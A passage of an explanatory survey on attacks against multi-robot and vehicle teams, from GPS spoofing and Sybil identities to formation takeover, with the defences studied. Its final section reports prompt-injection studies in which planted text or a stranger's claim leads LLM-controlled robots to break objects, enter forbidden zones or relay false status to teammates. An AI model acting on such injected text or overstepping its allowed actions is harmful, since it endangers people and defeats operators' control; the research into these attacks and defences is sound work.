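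Yao and colleagues simulated the spoofing by changing the GPS reading in software. Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from real drones in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*. They tested false position data against two collision-avoidance algorithms, ORCA and GLAS, using two simulators and small Crazyflie drones, and found that a single false value could push robots off course or even make them collide. Their stealthy attacks stayed within normal sensor noise. These tests used false data injection, so they don't show that a radio transmitter could produce the same errors in flight.

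### Why the false position is hard to spot

Many GPS spoofing detectors ignore errors of less than 10 metres, because ordinary GPS readings can be that far off. The drone that crashes is also different from the one that was spoofed, so an investigator who starts from the wreck may examine the wrong drone.

Algorithms that protect agreement against Byzantine robots don't solve the problem either. Yao and colleagues point out that every drone receives the same false position, so the swarm already agrees on it.

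The drones could measure the distances between them and compare these with their reported positions. If drones 4 and 5 report positions 20 metres apart but measure 12, at least one report is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (2023) notes that methods relying only on reported positions and distances between pairs fail to identify the misbehaving drone. *GNN based GPS spoofing detection for cellular connected UAV swarm* uses a graph neural network to compare reported positions with the pattern of communication links. This would expose a drone that reports a distant position but still has links to its old neighbours, though probably not an offset of 5 metres, which may not change any links.

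Yao and colleagues recommend comparing each drone's GPS reading with readings from its other sensors and allowing for sensor errors when tuning the controller. They have not tested how much either measure would help.

### Moving a car by half a metre

Vehicles can also share what they see, known as collaborative perception, so that a car behind a truck learns about a pedestrian it can't see itself. The vehicles may send raw lidar points, which takes a lot of bandwidth, or boxes around the objects they have detected. Most current research uses an option in between, in which each vehicle sends a feature map, a grid of numbers its neural network calculated from the lidar points. The receiving vehicle merges the maps and detects objects in the result.

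A compromised vehicle can send a false map. Earlier attacks made objects appear or disappear, which other vehicles can often notice. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, instead slightly shift a real car's reported position and let the victim's own software magnify the error. Suppose a car in the next lane seems to move half a metre closer over three frames (0.3 seconds), an apparent sideways speed of about 1.7 metres per second. If the victim's software extends this movement two seconds into the future, it predicts that the car will move another 3.3 metres, into the victim's lane. The victim brakes for a lane change that isn't happening. The attacker can also make a car that is moving into the victim's lane seem to stay out of it.

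The attacker has to outweigh the honest vehicles, which report the car's true position. It calculates what a lidar would have measured if the car were in the false position, then amplifies the resulting features by a factor of about two or three. A small neural network makes the final corrections. The calculation takes 36 milliseconds, fast enough for a system that shares data 10 to 20 times a second. The attacker knows the perception network, which is plausible if all the vehicles use the same one.

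In single frames of simulated traffic, the attack moved the detected box roughly where intended in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on how the victim merged the maps. On lidar data recorded by real vehicles, the figure was 76%. "Roughly" means that the overlap between the detected and intended boxes was more than half of their combined area.

The effect on driving is less certain. When the attack continued over several frames, the shifted car's predicted path came dangerously close to the victim in 19% to 50% of cases in simulated traffic data, but in only 7% to 11% in the real recordings. Zhang and colleagues also let a simulated car react to the attack. It braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 scenarios, and the risk of collision rose in 4 of 10 scenarios where the attack hid that another car was approaching. These simulations are few, and no real car has braked because of this attack.

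Existing defences check for disagreement between vehicles, but a shift of half a metre causes very little. CAD, for example, compares maps of free and occupied space and raises an alarm only if the conflicting area exceeds about 2.7 square metres. Other checks compare entire feature maps of about 140,000 cells, of which the attack changes only about 50. The existing checks tested against the multi-frame attack detected it in at most 13% of cases.

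The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, first selects objects that could affect the vehicle's driving. If the merged data and the vehicle's own sensor data differ on one of these objects, it compares all the vehicles' features inside that object's box, so the change is no longer lost among thousands of unaffected cells. With the threshold set so that 5% of honest cases cause an alarm, this comparison caught 58% to 84% of the multi-frame attacks in simulated traffic and about half of those on real recordings.

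PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification. The table compares the full attack with a version without the amplification and the final corrections, for single frames and shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres.

| Attack | Lidar data | Box moved as intended | Caught by CAD | Caught by PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Simulated | 75–94% | 47–73% | 96–99% |
| Full | Real recordings | 76% | 22% | 81% |
| Without amplification | Simulated | 42–68% | 14–22% | 9–15% |
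| Without amplification | Real recordings | 58% | 12% | 9% |

An attacker who expects PoseGuard can usually avoid detection by leaving out the amplification, though the attack then succeeds less often. False alarms are also a problem, because a 5% false-alarm rate would mean one every two seconds if a vehicle checked an object ten times a second. The earlier steps that select which objects to check should reduce the number, but Zhang and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

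### Making an honest vehicle look like a liar

Consistency checks treat a vehicle that disagrees with the others as probably faulty or malicious. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this without compromising any vehicle or sending any message. The attacker places an object on or beside the road that lidar detects from some directions but not others. One design is a hollow structure of parallel panels that lets laser beams through from one side and reflects them from another. Every vehicle honestly reports what its lidar detects, but the targeted vehicle reports no object while the others report one, so the check flags it for being in the minority.

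On simulated and recorded traffic data, the attack made a defence flag or suppress the targeted vehicle in up to 88% of scenarios. Losing that vehicle's data reduced the standard accuracy score for object detection by up to 6 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also built full-size prototypes and 3D-printed miniatures, but real lidar scans confirmed only that the objects look different from different sides.

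In the proposed defence, each vehicle first runs the check on its own perception and marks any disputed area as uncertain. The other vehicles then ignore that area when deciding which vehicles to trust. This reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%, depending on the setting. But a check sensitive enough to detect a small falsification will still react to honest disagreement. The attack was not tested against PoseGuard, which is built to detect smaller discrepancies.

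Most of these checks also use the receiving vehicle's own perception as a trusted reference. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes a defence for a harder case, in which the attacker may have compromised any of the vehicles, including the receiver, but not all of them.

### Danger zones for sensors and radios

An attacker may also disrupt every robot that enters a certain area, for example with a jammer. *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Cooperative Localization in Adversarial Environments* (Tasooji and Parasuraman, 2025) studies robots that have no GPS and locate themselves by measuring distances and directions to each other. In its model, sensor readings become unreliable in some zones and messages get lost in others, with the highest risk near the centre of each zone.

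Each robot compares a new measurement with its prediction. If the difference is above an upper threshold, the robot discards the measurement as a possible attack. If the difference is below a lower threshold, the robot doesn't send the measurement, because it would give the neighbours little new information. Only the remaining measurements update the team's estimates. The lower threshold is smaller in danger zones, so robots there exchange data more often.

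Tasooji and Parasuraman compared their estimator, a cubature Kalman filter, with two older types of Kalman filter on 17 robots that followed a leader through a turn. All three became less accurate when sensors and links failed, but the cubature filter had the smallest errors. As the radius of the zones grew from 0.2 to 0.5, the communication rate rose from 0.3 to 0.93 and the errors still increased. A widespread attack therefore uses up most of the bandwidth that the method is meant to save. They used the Robotarium, which offers both simulation and real robots, and don't separate the results from the two.

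An attacker can evade the discard threshold by keeping false readings just below it. In the tests, raising the threshold let through more false readings and increased the errors, but lowering it too far would discard genuine measurements. The method also assumes an accurate model of the sensor noise and the attacker, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold in practice.

Robots that can choose their routes can also avoid the danger zones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient Multi-Robot Target Tracking with Sensing and Communication Danger Zones*, planned routes for robots that follow moving targets without initially knowing where the zones are. When a robot loses its sensor, it estimates the zone's position and broadcasts it at once. If it loses its radio link, it keeps tracking alone while it tries to leave the zone, and reports the zone once it is back in contact.

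The planner then tries to keep every robot at a safe distance from each known sensing zone:

$$d - r + \nu \ge z_\epsilon\,\sigma$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the zone's estimated centre, $r$ is its radius, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about where the centre is, and $z_\epsilon$ depends on the accepted risk (about 1.64 for a risk of 5%). At that risk, a robot should stay at least 1.82 metres from the centre of a zone with a radius of 1 metre and an uncertainty of 0.5 metres. The term $\nu$ lets it go closer, with a penalty that the planner balances against better tracking. Without this term, a target could escape by driving into a danger zone.

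In simulations with two robots and a planner that had no way to recover, both robots lost their sensors and stopped moving, and the errors in the targets' estimated positions grew rapidly. When robots could recover but didn't share what they had learned, they clustered in the centre and tracked poorly. Li and colleagues also flew two Crazyflie drones that tracked two ground robots. When one drone was attacked, it left the attack zone and its report helped the other stay away, but the paper gives no error figures for these flights.

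In this model, an attack switches off a sensor or a link but never falsifies what a robot reports. Each robot avoids a zone because a teammate has reported it, without checking for itself. A compromised robot could therefore keep the whole team away from a target by reporting a danger zone that doesn't exist.

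## What can an attacker do by posing as team members?

A robot's report of a danger zone may not convince its teammates if no other robot confirms it. An attacker can fake that confirmation by sending messages under several invented names, which is called a Sybil attack. The aim is to gain disproportionate influence over the team, according to *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019). The attack requires no extra robots, because a fake teammate consists only of messages.

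An attacker posing as several teammates can defeat W-MSR, the rule by which robots discard extreme values, because the rule tolerates only a fixed number, $F$, of robots that send false values. One attacker posing as three robots counts as three towards that limit, so a team using $F = 1$ is no longer protected.

The fakes also make the network look safer than it is. Saulnier and colleagues' flocking robots treat a network as safe against $F$ liars if its algebraic connectivity $\lambda_2$ is above $4F$. When every robot has a link to every other, $\lambda_2$ equals the number of robots. The real team of four therefore fails the test for one liar, but adding two fakes raises $\lambda_2$ to 6, and the network passes. *Crowd Vetting* (2020) demonstrates this effect on random robot networks and proposes that robots pool their evidence about who is real before they calculate such properties.

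A team with a fixed, known membership could notice the extra names by counting them, but in an open team, where robots may join or leave during a mission, a new name may belong to a genuine newcomer. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2002 proof by Douceur that Sybil attacks are always possible in practical distributed networks without a central authority. Robots still have some evidence that ordinary computers lack, because every real teammate has a body and a radio in a particular place.

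### Eight drones exploring a building

*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of drones that map an area together. The main tests used eight drones on 40 maps of offices, warehouses, forests and tunnels. Another 30 maps covered three-storey buildings, buildings around an atrium, and caves.

Each drone has a depth camera with a range of 6 metres and builds its own map from 20-centimetre cells. It shares the map with teammates in radio range and announces which frontier, or edge of the explored space, it will visit next. The others then avoid frontiers within 6 metres of that one for 15 seconds. This prevents duplicated work, but a fake drone can announce frontiers to keep real drones away from places nobody is exploring. It can also send invented scans that make unexplored space look explored or a doorway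 look like a wall.

One of the eight drones is compromised. It explores honestly under its own name and runs up to eight fakes at a time. Mahesh and colleagues tested five ways of using them:

- **Weak:** all the fakes appear at the start and report walls at random distances.
- **Strong:** the fakes join one at a time and report plausible rooms. The attacker also puts their names on 80% of the real map data it forwards, and replaces a fake once most of the team has rejected it.
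- **Stealth:** as strong, but the fakes go only where no honest drone can see.
- **Targeted:** as strong, but the fakes claim the openings with the most unexplored space behind them and then report a wall across each.
- **Shadow:** as targeted, but each fake reports a position 0.3 metres from a real drone.

Without an attack, the team explored 99.8% of the space. The table shows the average over the 40 main maps when the drones had no defence.

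| Number of fakes | Weak attacker | Strong attacker | Stealth attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 75.1% | 86.1% | 91.4% |

The crude attacker did the most damage because the careful ones do less harm to avoid detection, which is no advantage against a team that checks nothing. Their first fake team member arrives after 8 seconds and the eighth after 36, by which time an unhindered team has explored a good part of the map. Much of what their fakes report is also true.

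Eight weak fake team members left 45% of the space unexplored in offices and 35% in tunnels, but only 12% in warehouses and 8% in forests. One false wall across an office doorway can hide a whole room, while in an open warehouse a drone can get behind the false wall by another route. Attacked teams explored almost as fast at first as teams that weren't attacked, then stopped early because the rest of the map looked complete. In one office, a team facing four strong fakes stopped after 233 seconds with 72% explored.

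The three-storey buildings have even narrower bottlenecks, since only two shafts, each 2 metres wide, lead through each floor. Four targeted fakes reduced exploration there to 82.3% on average and to 34.6% on the worst map, where the drones hardly got beyond the ground floor. Four strong fakes reduced the average to 85.5%, a difference well within the uncertainty with only ten maps. The targeted attack worked more consistently, though, keeping the team below 92% on seven maps, compared with three for the strong attack. In the atrium buildings, where the floors meet around a large open space, the team still explored 93.1% under the targeted attack.

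### Checking what a stranger has reported

The first defence is an audit in which each drone records which identity reported each cell and compares the report with its own camera's reading when it later sees that cell. It ignores mismatches that could have an innocent cause, for instance where it has seen too little of the surrounding area.

The drone then estimates how likely it is that more than 2% of an identity's reports are wrong. If it has checked $n$ cells and found $c$ wrong, it describes the unknown error rate $e$ with a Beta distribution, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely and narrows as evidence comes in. The probability works out as

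$$P(e > 0.02) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n+1}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{\,n+1-k}$$

If this probability exceeds 99%, the drone revokes the identity, which means it stops trusting that identity and deletes everything it reported. With 100 checked cells, five wrong ones give a probability of 98.4% and six give 99.6%, so the drone revokes the identity at six. With 1,000 checked cells, 31 wrong ones are enough, so the error rate that leads to revocation falls from 6% to 3.1%. In calibration runs, the worst honest drone had an error rate of only 0.04%.

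During the first few checks, this test doesn't prevent a drone from revoking a teammate on thin evidence, although Mahesh and colleagues argue that it does. The test starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, so the probability is already 98% before the drone has checked any cells, and it rises to 99.96% if the first cell is wrong. This probably matters little in practice, because the drone applies the test once a second and its camera covers many cells in that time.

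The audit alone restored exploration to at least 99.4%. It was much less successful at removing false data, because a few invented walls can go undetected among thousands of correct empty cells. The table shows the median number of false cells in each honest drone's map under attack by four strong fakes. Each defence includes the ones above it.

| Defence | Offices | Warehouses | Forests | Tunnels |
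|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,496 | 19,737 | 12,906 | 122,971 |
| Audit | 2,445 | 5,337 | 992 | 66,507 |
| Presence check | 1,152 | 4,174 | 922 | 54,662 |
| Body required for trust | 164 | 2,155 | 323 | 38,925 |
| Quarantine | 53 | 66 | 50 | 120 |
| For comparison: no attacker, no defence | 60 | 61 | 54 | 107 |

### Looking for a body

The presence check relies on fake identities having no bodies. When an identity claims a position in clear view of the camera, the drone looks for another drone there. It revokes the identity once it calculates a 99% probability that the body is missing more than half the time. This takes six failed checks if the identity has never passed one. The simulated camera overlooks a real drone one time in ten, so an honest drone would fail six independent checks in a row about once in a million times.

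At this level, a drone also trusts any identity that has passed 2,000 cell checks with at most 1% wrong, and it lets trusted identities support each other's reports. Against the stealth attacker, whose fakes stay out of sight, this increased the number of false cells in offices from 935 to 2,168, probably because fakes earned trust with relabelled real data and then supported each other's reports. The third level removed this effect by requiring a drone to see an identity's body before trusting it.

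Only the fourth level, a quarantine, reduced false data to the normal amount in all four kinds of map. A drone stores an identity's reports but doesn't use them until it has confirmed the identity. To do so, the drone must see the identity's body itself, or at least two others whose bodies it has seen must report seeing that body.

Without an attacker, the quarantine increased the average time to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds. Under the strong and stealth attacks, exploration took 164 seconds with the quarantine and 213 with the third level, which kept sending drones to verify what the fake team members had reported.

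### Fakes that get past the quarantine

A drone's presence in the right place doesn't prove that it sent the message. The shadow attacker exploits this by placing each fake team member next to a real drone. Under this attack, 782 false cells per map survived the quarantine, rising to 38,528 in tunnels.

The fifth level therefore binds each body to one identity. If several identities claim the same body, it is assigned to the one whose reported position is closest, and the others count as absent. This reduced the false cells to 57, the same level as without an attack. It also fixed two other failures of the quarantine, in three of the ten caves and in teams of 16, where fakes had probably matched real bodies by accident.

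However, the margin is small. A drone flying at 1.5 metres per second takes a fifth of a second to cover the 0.3 metres between itself and the fake drone shadowing it, so a slightly late message can make the fake look closer. An attacker could also place the fake just ahead of the real drone, which Mahesh and colleagues didn't test.

Two compromised drones working together, with four fakes each, left 1,386 false cells per map despite the quarantine, although exploration recovered to 99.7%. Mahesh and colleagues suspect that each drone vouched for the other's fakes, which would satisfy the two-witness rule. They did not test the binding rule against this attack.

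Across 2,350 missions, only two honest drones lost trust, each with just one teammate in a team of 16. One had four contradictions among 45 checked wall cells, which gives a probability of 99.8% by the formula above. With three contradictions, the probability would have been 98.7% and the drone would have kept its teammate's trust. The other lost trust because the binding rule had permanently assigned a body to the wrong identity in a crowded tunnel.

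In these simulations, every drone had its exact position and could tell other drones apart from background objects. A real drone's position estimate drifts, which would make honest drones' maps disagree. All the honest drones took off at the start, so the results don't show how long the quarantine would delay a genuine newcomer. The compromised drone also never sent false information under its own valid name.

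### One transmitter behind many names

An attacker with one radio sends the messages of all its fake team members from the same place. Gil and colleagues use this to expose the fakes without needing to see the robots. A Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver both directly and by reflecting off walls and objects. Its strength from each direction forms a fingerprint, which is hard for the sender to fake because it depends on the surroundings.

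Measuring direction normally takes a large array of antennas, which is too bulky for a small drone. This method simulates a larger array by having the drone spin on the spot with two antennas 20 centimetres apart. It uses the ratio of the signals at the two antennas. If the attacker transmits twice as strongly under one name to look like a different robot, both signals double and the ratio stays the same.

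The drone then calculates a confidence score for each identity $i$:

$$\alpha_i = \beta_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - \gamma_{ij})$$

The factor $\beta_i$ is near 1 if $i$'s signal comes from the direction of the position that $i$ reports. The factor $\gamma_{ij}$ is near 1 if $i$ and $j$ have the same fingerprint. If two names share a transmitter and $\gamma_{ij}$ is 0.9, neither can score above 0.1, even if one of them reports its true position.

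The researchers tested this indoors with quadrotors as receivers and ten small ground robots, one of which could pose as up to nine additional robots. They flagged every identity with a score below 0.5 and compared the results with an older method that uses only signal strength.

| Attacker | Fakes caught (direction) | Honest robots flagged (direction) | Fakes caught (strength) | Honest robots flagged (strength) |
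|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

They also measured the effect on two tasks. In the first, two quadrotors had to position themselves near the robots they served, while an attacker faked a crowd of robots elsewhere in the room. Without protection, the quadrotors ended up an average of 3.77 metres from the best positions. When the quadrotors weighted each robot by its confidence score, the error was 0.02 metres.

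In the second task, one quadrotor delivered packages to each reported position, returning to its depot after every delivery. There were two honest robots and six false positions. The average route was 41.78 metres without protection, 20.92 with the signal-strength method and 12.05 with fingerprints. Visiting only the real robots would have taken 10.91 metres. The quadrotor either visits a position or doesn't, so the score has to be turned into a yes or no, and a single wrong classification does more harm than in the first task.

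The method is weakest where nothing reflects the signal. In a chamber that absorbs radio waves, an honest robot directly in line with the attacker received a low score because its signal had the same single peak as the attacker's. The receiver could distinguish the two only when they were at least 3 degrees apart, or about 60 centimetres at the test distance of 12 metres. In an ordinary room, reflections allowed it to distinguish them even when they were exactly in line. Drones over an open field would have fewer reflections to distinguish them.

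The experiments also assume that the receiving drones are honest and that each attacker has one antenna. An attacker with a separate transmitter for each fake identity could give each one its own fingerprint. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) considers attackers who work together. In the related design from 2019, each robot needs only one antenna and carries small tags that reflect incoming signals in turn. These reflections create the differences that the receiver would otherwise need several antennas to detect. Noise affects all these measurements, so their guarantees are only probabilistic, as *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out.

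### Taking a robot's place in a formation

An attacker can also take over the role of a real team member. *Sneak Attack against Mobile Robotic Networks under Formation Control* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) describes how an outside robot could do this without access to the team's network or knowledge of its control software.

The attacker first records the robots' positions as they settle into formation and fits a linear model to them to estimate which robots follow which. It then drives up to individual robots so that they dodge it as an obstacle, and learns how they react. In the simulation, 25 recorded reactions were enough to predict the direction of a dodge with about 93% accuracy.

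Next, the attacker picks a victim that has many followers but follows few other robots. It repeatedly gets in the victim's path, pushing it away until it loses contact with the robots it follows. The attacker then moves into the victim's place. In the model, followers accept a replacement if it stays closer to the expected position than the original does for long enough. This assumption is plausible for robots that coordinate only by sight and cannot check each other's identities.

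In a simulated formation of 17 robots, the attacker displaced a robot with three followers, and all three began to follow the attacker. The attacker could drive at 1 metre per second, much faster than the formation's 0.2 metres per second.

*Securing Mobile Robotic Networks Against Replacement Attack* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence for robots that also exchange messages. The attacker jams the victim's radio and broadcasts under its name. It has to stay close to the victim, so that the other robots detect two objects and can't tell which is the real one. Until they settle on one, the followers steer by a weighted average of the two positions. They accept the attacker only if it has been closer than the victim to every follower for a set time, and the victim has left the base station's radio range while the attacker is still within it.

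The first condition is impossible to meet if the victim is directly between two followers, because any position closer to one is further from the other. If all the victim's followers are on one side, the attacker only has to move slightly towards them. The attacker may therefore try to push the victim out from between its followers, which is difficult if the followers move with it.

In simulations with 12 robots, the attack failed with one set of weights between robots and succeeded with another, in which one follower gave the victim's position a weight of only 0.2. The defence thus works better when followers respond strongly to the robot that the attacker is trying to replace. But if an attacker compromises that robot in another way, its false data will also move those followers further.

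### Leaving the route while reporting that all is well

A compromised robot can also masquerade without changing its identity, by leaving its assigned route and reporting the positions where it should have been. A central server will miss the detour if it checks the robots only by comparing their reports with the plan. Wardega, Tron and Li (2019), in *Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks*, studied an attacker who uses such a detour to enter a forbidden area, such as one where people are working.

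Other robots may notice the detour. In the study's grid worlds, two robots see each other when they are in neighbouring cells, and they report this to the server. The attacker knows the whole plan, so it can look for a detour that neither misses an expected sighting nor causes an unexpected one. It found such a detour in over 90% of ordinary plans on 8 by 8 grids with three to ten robots, and in over 95% on larger grids with obstacles.

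The proposed defence plans the sightings along with the routes. If the plan has robots C and D pass each other often enough, neither has time to reach the forbidden area between sightings without missing one. The planner must find routes for which no undetected detour exists, and that is a very slow search. The researchers gave it two hours for each of 50 problems of each size:

| Grid | Robots | Ordinary plan already safe | Safe plan found | No answer in time |
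|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 24 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 31 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 34 |
| 15 × 15 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 43 |

Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, extended the idea to robots that move freely instead of from cell to cell. If teammates see a robot at point $q_1$ at time $t_1$ and at $q_2$ at time $t_2$, and its top speed is $v$, it can have visited a point $q$ in between only if

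$$d(q_1, q) + d(q, q_2) \le v\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

where $d$ is distance. These points form an ellipse, and the plan is safe if no such ellipse touches a forbidden area. Suppose the sightings are 6 metres apart and the robot can drive at 1 metre per second. If 10 seconds pass between them, it can stray up to 4 metres from the middle of the direct line. If only 7 seconds pass, it can stray 1.8 metres.

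Frequent meetings force robots away from their best routes, and a safe plan may not exist. Yang and Tron therefore add spare robots and assign a small sub-team to each route. A spare can leave its sub-team to observe another one while the rest stay on the best route. The drawback is that this requires a larger fleet.

### Releasing the plan in short pieces

A server can also make detours riskier for a compromised robot by announcing only the next few steps of the plan, as Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) propose in *HOLA ROBOTS*. The server keeps the ordinary routes, but the compromised robot doesn't know where its teammates will be later, so it can't be certain that a detour will go unseen.

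Before making an announcement, the server checks whether it would give any robot that certainty. It assumes that each robot follows the announced steps and could afterwards go anywhere it has time to reach. If a teammate might see the attacker on every possible detour, the announcement is safe. Otherwise, the server shortens it and checks again. If all announcements pass this check, an attacker who insists on certainty provably won't leave its route.

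They tested the method on 100 problems with 10 to 100 robots on 32 by 32 grids. Even when the server announced only one step at a time, about 2% of cases didn't pass the check. With longer announcements, the share that passed fell to about 70% for ten robots but stayed above 95% for more than 70 robots. The check took 48 seconds on average for ten robots and about two minutes for a hundred, although a server can check several robots in parallel.

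The guarantee doesn't cover a bold attacker, who takes the detour without being certain of escaping detection. When the server relied only on the robots' own position reports and released the whole plan, it missed nearly all of these detours. With sightings and checked announcements, it missed 22% of them in fleets of 100 robots. It missed more in smaller fleets because the robots met less often.

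When the server announced one step at a time, it missed 80% of bold detours without sightings and 16% with them. When it announced more than 25 steps, it missed about 94% without sightings and about 64% with them. Most of the defence's benefit therefore comes from sightings rather than short announcements, but sightings are much less effective if the attacker knows the plan far in advance.

Short announcements can cause delays, because robots that know only their next step must stop if the following message is late. Some warehouses already accept these delays. Cao's coordinator for carriers and forklifts releases a few steps at a time to avoid collisions when robots run late. Sightings by other robots could help it check the "completed" reports that its proof relies on.

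Wardega and colleagues also assume that compromised robots can't coordinate with each other. If they can, one could falsely report seeing another at its planned location, much as the two colluding drones probably vouched for each other's fakes.

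## What changes when robots coordinate through language models?

Some newer robot teams coordinate through large language models (LLMs), neural networks that take in and produce text. Their messages can be ordinary sentences about anything, which are harder to compare with a plan or a sensor reading than a numerical position report is. An attacker may need only a plausible false statement to exploit such a team, whereas exploiting a learned 16-bit code required training a network to find the damaging bits.

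### How a teammate's sentence becomes an instruction

An LLM usually works as a robot's high-level planner. It picks actions from a fixed list, such as moving to a position or sending a message, and conventional software carries them out. In *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) built the model's input, or prompt, from a description of the task, recent events, the current state of the world, the actions open to each robot and comments from the other robots. A separate program checked that the model's answer had the right format and used only available actions. If it didn't, the program prompted the model for a new plan.

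This check doesn't detect a plan based on a false message. Driving into an occupied cell can be an available action, and Chen and colleagues relied on the planner to avoid collisions.

The model receives the whole prompt as one text, so the format doesn't enforce any distinction the designer intends between orders, such as the task description, and information, such as a teammate's comment. If robot C writes that D should wait outside the aisle, D's model may treat the sentence like an order from the operator. Teams need some of this flexibility, since robots that ignored each other's requests couldn't divide up work. Prompt injection attacks exploit this flexibility by hiding instructions in text that the model should treat only as information.

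*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) showed that false text in one robot's observations can mislead another robot without any message between them. In a simulated kitchen, a single call to a language model chose the actions of two robots, Alice and Bob. The researchers inserted false text into Alice's observations, as if its camera had captured a notice on the wall. In all five runs, Bob tried to break objects the attacker wanted broken, although its own observations were unaltered. When the researchers altered only Bob's observations, Alice never tried to break those objects.

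They attribute the difference to Alice's data coming first in the prompt, which they say led the model to choose Alice's action before it reached the false text in Bob's observations. But a model that answers in a single call receives the whole prompt before it produces any action, so the cause may instead be the order in which it writes the actions.

In a repeat of the test, Bob followed the attacker in three of five runs when the robots shared a call, and in none of five when each had its own. But the robots still shared a memory, and text written to exploit that memory misled Bob in one of five runs. These are small samples from one 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini.

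### Three ways to organise the team

Attacks spread differently depending on who talks to whom. Chen and colleagues compared several arrangements, three of which let robots pass on claims:

- **Peer dialogue:** each robot has its own LLM. The robots take turns to comment, and each prompt includes the comments made so far, until one model issues a final plan for everyone.
- **Dialogue after a central plan:** a central LLM proposes a plan, and the robots then discuss it as in peer dialogue.
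- **Central planner with feedback:** a central LLM assigns the actions, and each robot's LLM agrees or objects. The planner revises the plan until all of them agree.

Chen and colleagues tested four tasks in 2023 with no attacker present, and the central planner with feedback did best on all of them. On one task, moving boxes between robot arms, it succeeded 82.5% of the time, compared with 25% for peer dialogue, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025). The models in peer dialogue often repeated each other or kept proposing the same action.

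### Reaching a whole team through one robot

In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, a 2026 paper for the AI conference IJCAI, Huang, Liu and colleagues studied an attacker who can talk to only one robot in a team whose robots talk to each other. The simulated robots patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted hazardous cargo. The attacker first tried to win the robot's cooperation, then had it spread a message to its teammates, and finally pushed for unsafe actions.

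The experiments produced 832 unsafe events. The robot that the attacker talked to triggered 38.5% of them directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 61.5%. In 44.2% of the events, the attacker's influence had passed from robot to robot at least three times.

A model that refuses unsafe requests can still pass on or act on a teammate's false message. On the warehouse patrol, GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting direct requests to break the rules, but its infectiousness was 0.62, not much below the 0.69 of the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Infectiousness runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the other robots carried out the unsafe actions open to them, with more weight on actions triggered through several robots. The attack also took fewer rounds with GPT-5.1 (4.4) than with GPT-3.5-Turbo (11.5).

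Two of the paper's other scores are easy to misread. Obedience reached 1.00 in one setting, which means that the first robot carried out every request it had accepted, not every request it received. Stealthiness is the share of all messages that were sent between robots rather than by the attacker. A high score means that the attacker sent relatively few messages, not that a detector would miss the attack.

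### An outsider and an insider

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, an August 2026 follow-up by the same research group, extended the tests to all three arrangements and added a second attacker. The outsider has black-box access and can only talk to one robot. The insider controls one robot, knows its message format and observations, and can write to the others as a genuine member of the team.

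The researchers simulated five tasks:

| Task | Robots | Example of an unsafe action | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse patrol | 6 ground robots | Leaving the assigned zone | Peer dialogue |
| Hospital | 3 ground robots | Filming in a private area | Peer dialogue |
| Cargo escort | 5 ground robots | Handling hazardous cargo without permission | Peer dialogue |
| Ground-and-air patrol | 6 ground robots, 3 drones | Entering a forbidden zone | Both arrangements with a central LLM |
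| Matching items to carriers | 8 ground robots | Approving a handover that should not happen | Both arrangements with a central LLM |

The researchers ran every task with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen3 represent models that Unitree has built into its Go2 robot dogs. The researchers tested each combination of task and model with and without task-specific safety instructions in the prompt.

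The outsider's attack works by making a claim seem to come from a team member. A robot may refuse a stranger's order to enter a closed zone, but accept the stranger's unsupported claim that the zone is now open and repeat it to the team as a status report. Its teammates then receive the unsupported claim from a trusted sender, in the usual format, with no sign that it came from a stranger. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program that has it to act on their behalf.

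The form a false claim takes as it spreads depends on how the robots coordinate. If the claim comes after a central plan, it can look like a refinement of that plan. If the central planner takes feedback, a false report can lead the planner to issue a new order, and the robot that receives the order may never see the report behind it.

### Accepting a claim and acting on it

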